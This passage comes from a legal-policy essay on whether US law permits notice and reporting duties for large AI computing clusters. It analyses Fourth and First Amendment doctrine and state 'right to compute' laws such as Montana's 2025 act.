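Filing a report is different from letting an official in to verify it. The Los Angeles law at issue in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) required hotels to keep guest records and show them to any police officer on demand. Police could arrest a hotelier who refused. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the duty to show the records, by five votes to four, because hoteliers had no chance to have a neutral person review the demand before they complied. It left the duty to keep records in place. In the Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015), the city attorney said the ruling upheld "the lion's share" of the law.

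The review the Court required doesn't have to slow an inspection much. According to JD Supra, an officer whose request is refused can issue an administrative subpoena on the spot, and the owner can then contest it. The Constitution therefore probably doesn't require a judge's approval for follow-up questions, though Congress could.

The government might argue that data centres aren't entitled to even this protection. The Court has allowed inspections with fewer safeguards in a few closely regulated industries, such as selling guns or running a mine. In *Patel*, it refused to add hotels because they don't pose a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Whether a large cluster poses such a risk is the factual question that divides supporters of notice from libertarians. Little, in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, read *Patel* as narrowing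 the exception. It would also be odd to call an industry closely regulated when Congress had only just begun to regulate it.

*Patel* would also apply if sellers kept the records, as in Mill's poison register. Officials who wanted to see them would have to give the seller a chance to object.

### Facts and opinions

The First Amendment limits what the state can make people say. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court ruled that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering up the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his number plate. Laws that compel speech normally face strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American constitutional law, and few laws pass it. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest, such as national security, and is narrowly tailored, meaning that it burdens no more speech than necessary.

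Courts apply an easier test, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), to some commercial disclosures. In that case, an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to mention those costs. As Lu explains the test, the state may require a disclosure that is purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome if it is reasonably related to a substantial government interest.

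An engineer can check the statement "this cluster can perform 10²⁰ operations a second" against the chips' specifications, and once the law defines how to count operations, two honest engineers should get the same answer. Lu expects courts to uphold a duty to report facts like this, since providers already collect them and courts readily accept national security as a substantial interest.

The statement "this model could be misused" is quite different, because a company has to decide what counts as misuse, how likely it is and how much the model would add to what people can already find online. Experts disagree about all of these, and a company may sincerely believe that its model is harmless. Lu thinks a duty to report such judgements could face a harder test than *Zauderer*. This view has some support in a 2024 ruling by a federal appeals court that California probably couldn't make social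 media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism.

Test results fall in between. A company that reports its model's score on a published cybersecurity test is stating a fact, even if people dispute what the score means. A regulator that wants to know how dangerous a model is would therefore be wise to ask for the scores and draw its own conclusions.

Lu notes that several appeals courts have extended the *Zauderer* test beyond misleading advertisements. A company might still object that *Zauderer* is about advertising, and that a confidential report to BIS doesn't advertise anything. But neither do tax returns or customs declarations, and the government could hardly collect taxes if every compulsory form had to pass strict scrutiny.

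### Code as speech

Some opponents of regulation go further and argue that computing is a form of expression. The idea comes from disputes in the 1990s over export controls on encryption. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment covers encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Other courts have distinguished code that expresses something from code that only makes a machine work.

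Lu uses this principle to argue against rules that would force a provider to break its own encryption. In 2016 the FBI got a court order requiring Apple to write software to get around the security of a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple argued that this was compelled speech, but the FBI found another way into the phone and the courts never settled the point.

Lu argues that a cloud company's encryption expresses its commitment to privacy, so an order to build a back door would make the company write code that contradicts that commitment. Strict scrutiny would then apply, and the order would probably fail. Security is a compelling interest, but a back door would expose every customer to catch a few, and a determined criminal could add his own encryption or split the work into smaller jobs.

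The conclusion seems right, but one part of the argument for it is weak. If a product expresses whatever its maker has promised about it, then almost any product regulation compels speech. A car company that advertises speed could claim that a mandatory speed limiter compels its speech. A customer whose data the government wanted to decrypt would have a simpler objection under the Fourth Amendment, particularly after *Chatrie*.

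None of this helps an opponent of a purchase notice much, because the buyer doesn't have to write code, weaken a product or break a promise. A better First Amendment argument would treat chips as the modern equivalent of a printing press. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink, partly because it singled out the press and partly because an exemption left only a few large newspapers paying it. A compute threshold also covers only a handful of large companies, whose machines produce an enormous amount of text.

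But the Minnesota tax applied only to publishers, whereas a notice rule would apply equally to a company that used its chips to design drugs. Giving notice would also cost the buyer almost nothing. The First Amendment argument would be much stronger against a licence, because an official who can refuse someone a press can stop him from publishing.

### What a notice rule could require

On the present state of the law, Congress could probably require the following without much constitutional risk:

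- a report from the owner of a very large cluster, giving its location and its speed by a method that the law defines
- a report from a cloud provider on a very large customer, giving the customer's name, the amount spent and the total computing used
- records of large sales that the seller keeps, and that officials can obtain by a subpoena the seller has a chance to contest.

Legal doubt begins with these requirements, which run roughly from the mildest to the most serious:

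- open-ended questions that go beyond the facts an owner already has
- logs detailed enough to show where individual users were and when
- inspections on demand, with penalties for an owner who asks for a review first
- a company's opinion on whether a model is dangerous
- a duty on cloud providers to search their customers' data
- a duty to build tools that decrypt it.

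## State laws that declare a right to compute

The Supreme Court has never recognised a right to own chips, so some opponents of AI regulation have asked state legislatures to create one. Montana created one in April 2025. Its law requires state and local restrictions on computing to pass a test much like strict scrutiny. A simple notice rule probably wouldn't face such a test under the federal Constitution.

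### From cryptocurrency to AI

The movement grew out of campaigns for access to encryption and, later, for cryptocurrency. Daniel Zolnikov, the Republican state senator who sponsored Montana's act, had already won a 2023 law protecting cryptocurrency mining, in which people run computers to earn digital coins. The Montana Legislature's *Right to mine digital assets* (2025) bars cities and counties from keeping mining businesses out of industrial zones or imposing requirements on them that do not apply to other data centres.

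In New Hampshire the idea came from Steve Cobb, who had moved there with the Free State Project. The project encourages libertarians to settle in the state. Cobb wrote a model policy and took the idea to Keith Ammon, a Republican state representative. In an article that the R Street Institute featured, Cobb summed up the right in terms close to Nozick's, saying that people may do something "until you violate somebody else's rights".

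Ammon said he drafted a constitutional amendment largely because of Biden's 2023 executive order, which he considered overreach and thought would likely favor big companies over start-ups. Cobb was more worried about California's frontier-model bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The Frontier Institute, the free-market think tank behind the Montana bill, pointed to the more than 600 AI bills introduced in state legislatures that year. Compute reporting therefore helped provoke these laws, but nobody wrote them with a short hardware report specifically in mind.

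### Montana's act, clause by clause

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which began as Senate Bill 212, opens with findings about two rights in the state constitution: the right to acquire, possess and protect property and the right to free expression. The legislature found that these "embody the notion of a fundamental right" to own and use technological tools. That wording is vague, and it can't change the constitution, because the courts decide what the constitution means. But a judge might treat it as evidence of what the legislators wanted.

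Restrictions on privately owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The word "demonstrably" suggests the government needs evidence as well as a good argument.

"Computational resources" covers almost anything that helps people compute or handle information, including hardware, software, sensors, networks, services and analogue tools. The definition has no size threshold, so the owner of a laptop has the same right as the owner of 100,000 H100s.

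A compelling interest is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The legislature gave four examples:

- ensuring that critical infrastructure run by AI has a risk management policy
- dealing with deception and fraud
- protecting people, especially children, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
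- preventing or ending common-law nuisances from data centres, such as constant noise next door.

The act also imposes one duty. Anyone who uses a "critical" AI system to control critical infrastructure, wholly or partly, must write a reasonable risk management policy after putting the system into use. A system is critical if it makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision", which the act does not define. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the bill under its original title, which referred to shutdowns of critical infrastructure, but legislators replaced the shutdown requirement with the written policy. The act does not require operators to send the policy to anyone, and it sets no penalty for failing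 to write one.

### The model act and the other states

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organisation that drafts bills for state legislators to copy, adopted a model *Right to Compute Act* on 11 August 2025, according to the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025). The model uses nearly the same words as Montana's act but omits the duty to write a risk policy. It still lists such policies among the compelling interests, so a state that adopted the model could require them later.

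New Hampshire came closest to following Montana. The House rejected Ammon's constitutional amendment on 7 January 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026), but an ordinary bill, HB 1124, got further. The New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026) records that a House committee backed the bill 15–0 and the House passed it on 11 March. The Senate sent it to interim study on 14 May, which ended its progress for the session. Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026), an advocacy group's page on the bill, counts 96 public submissions against it and 11 in support.

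No second state appears to have enacted a general right to compute by December 2026. Ohio's HB 392 was in a House committee, according to the Ohio Legislature's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, and Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) did not list it among the bills still moving in late April 2026. The South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) also went to committee. In February, Virginia legislators postponed their version to the next session. In June, Arizona's governor vetoed a bill that would have barred state agencies from making rules specifically about computing resources unless the legislature had told them to address a particular harm. She called it redundant and a barrier to responsible use of AI, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2592*.

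The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1521* (2026) combines a right to compute with mandatory reporting. A person could sue the government for violating the right and recover damages, a remedy Montana's act does not mention. But companies using AI to run critical infrastructure without human oversight would have to file a yearly statement that they had a risk policy and were following it. The state would keep the statements in a public registry, and a company that failed to file could owe up to $10,000. The bill's author evidently thought that some compulsory reporting was compatible with the right.

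### Applying the act to a notice rule

Suppose that a Montana agency with the necessary authority adopts a notice rule. Anyone who installs a cluster faster than 10²⁰ operations a second, the threshold in Biden's order, must report its owner, location and speed within 30 days or pay a fine. If an owner sued under the act, a court might have to decide four questions:

1. Does a duty to report restrict ownership or use?
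2. If so, must the owner also show that it infringes property rights or free expression?
3. Is early warning about dangerous AI a compelling interest?
4. Is notice necessary for that purpose, and is it the least restrictive means?

The agency would argue that the owner can still buy, run and sell the chips. The act defines a government action as one that "restricts the common or intended use" of computing resources, and a report filed after installation doesn't restrict any use. The act's test mentions ownership, but this definition doesn't.

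The owner would answer that the definition includes any "condition" and that a duty backed by a fine is a condition of lawfully owning the cluster. The owner might also claim that "privately own" includes keeping the cluster private, but the phrase more naturally means ownership by private persons.

The agency's argument is stronger. Montana already makes companies with large amounts of business equipment list it for the tax authorities. If a duty to report property counted as a restriction on owning it, the state would have to show a compelling interest before requiring a company to list its computers for tax, and it is hard to believe the legislature intended that. A rule that made the owner file ten days before switching the machines on would be different, because it would delay their use.

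The law's awkward grammar leaves unclear whether an owner must prove infringement. The test applies to restrictions on ownership or use, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". An owner would say that the legislature declared every such restriction an infringement. The agency would say that the owner must prove infringement, and that a short factual report takes no property and silences nobody. It might add that a corporation is not a citizen, but that reading would exclude most owners of large clusters from the law's protection, even though its supporters hoped to attract data centres.

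The act's four listed interests don't include early warning, but the list is expressly not exhaustive. Preventing mass deaths must matter at least as much as preventing deepfakes, which is listed. The act's preamble also acknowledges industry leaders' concern that some powerful computing poses "a high risk to public health and safety". The owner would reply that a list of chips doesn't prevent deaths. Montana would have to explain what its officials could do with the warning, which is harder for a state than for a federal government that controls exports and runs intelligence agencies.

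The agency would struggle most to show that a new report was "demonstrably necessary". Notice is milder than a licence, and a sworn report is more reliable than public estimates, but the state has alternatives. Nobody can connect 100,000 H100s to the grid without the electricity company knowing, and the state could also have chip sellers keep the records.

A simple notice rule would probably survive a challenge under these laws, but only because a court would probably decide that it isn't a restriction. The open-ended questionnaire in BIS's 2024 draft would be more vulnerable, especially if an owner had to stop work to answer it. Under the nuisance exception, an agency could also ask data centres how much noise they expect to make, but it would learn little about AI from the answers.

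The result would be different if the legislature passed the notice rule itself. Montana's act covers every branch of state government, but a later legislature can make an exception to it or repeal it because it is an ordinary statute. The main prohibition in Ohio's bill names only local governments and state agencies, so it doesn't purport to bind the legislature. A constitutional amendment like Ammon's would have bound legislators too.

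### Why the act cannot block a federal rule

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. If Congress required notice of large clusters, an owner in Billings would have to file it regardless of Montana's act. The act defines government as state and local bodies, and a separate section bars any interpretation that would override federal law.

Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, writing for the James Madison Institute, calls a right to compute a "firewall" against measures including the compute thresholds in Biden's order. But a state law could not have stopped BIS from collecting the reports required under that order. The Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress can't order state officers to run a federal programme, so Montana could at most have refused to let its own officials help BIS, which would hardly have needed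 them.

The federal government might also challenge state notice rules. According to an Arizona State Senate summary, another of President Trump's executive orders directed the government to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with its policy of light regulation.

### Whom these laws serve

Supporters present the laws as protection for individuals and small firms. ALEC Action, ALEC's lobbying affiliate, argued in *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026) that citizens shouldn't have to persuade officials that a technology is lawful, and that the government should have to justify restricting it. Thierer welcomed this reversal of the burden of proof. Like his case for permissionless innovation, the argument is stronger against licences than against notice. Under Montana's wording, the owner must also show that there is a restriction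 before the burden moves to the government.

Barkley adds that entrepreneurs and universities need assurance that officials won't ban new chips or models just because they are powerful. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (2025) argues that broad AI rules would widen the gap between people with and without advanced tools. The same group told BIS in 2024 that the government would benefit from data on advanced AI, so a person can favour a state right to compute without rejecting federal reporting.

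Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports critics' warning that the laws could mainly help big corporations by making AI projects harder for states and cities to regulate. The Local Solutions Support Center, which campaigns against state interference with local government, objects that most of the bills would hold local rules, including fees and tests, to a very high legal standard. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the idea "deeply out of touch" with a public that wants rules for AI.

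ALEC Action denies that the right is a "carveout" for AI companies, and points out that states could still act against fraud, illegal deepfakes and nuisances. This answer is fair on fraud but weaker on data centres. Neighbours could already sue over a nuisance, but a county that wanted to limit a data centre's water use might have to prove a compelling interest. Virginia's bill partly avoids this problem by expressly preserving local rules on zoning, noise and building safety. Montana's act has no such clause, and its backers had data centres in mind. Tanner Avery of the Frontier Institute said it would help make Montana "a world-class destination for AI and Data Center investment", according to Mountain States Policy Center's *Montana sets the pace with the Right to Compute Act*.

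No court appears to have decided a case under the act by December 2026, though Montanans fought over data centres that summer. In July, Yellowstone County's commissioners decided to ask a court whether residents could lawfully propose a public vote on new data centres. News From The States reports that the county's lawyers worried about a state Supreme Court ruling on zoning and wind farms. In Butte-Silver Bow, residents wanted to limit construction, and *Citizens group gets temporary reprieve in Butte-Silver Bow data center lawsuit* (Drew, 2026) describes an August order about the deadline for collecting signatures. These disputes don't support the charge that companies are using the act to defeat local rules. But officials may drop a proposal for fear of a lawsuit, which would leave no court record.

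A legislature that mainly wanted to protect individuals could write a narrower law. Arizona did so in 2025 with the House of Representatives' *HB 2342*, which barred cities and counties from restricting the lawful use of computing power in a home. The law protects a hobbyist who runs servers at home, but not the owner of a large data centre.
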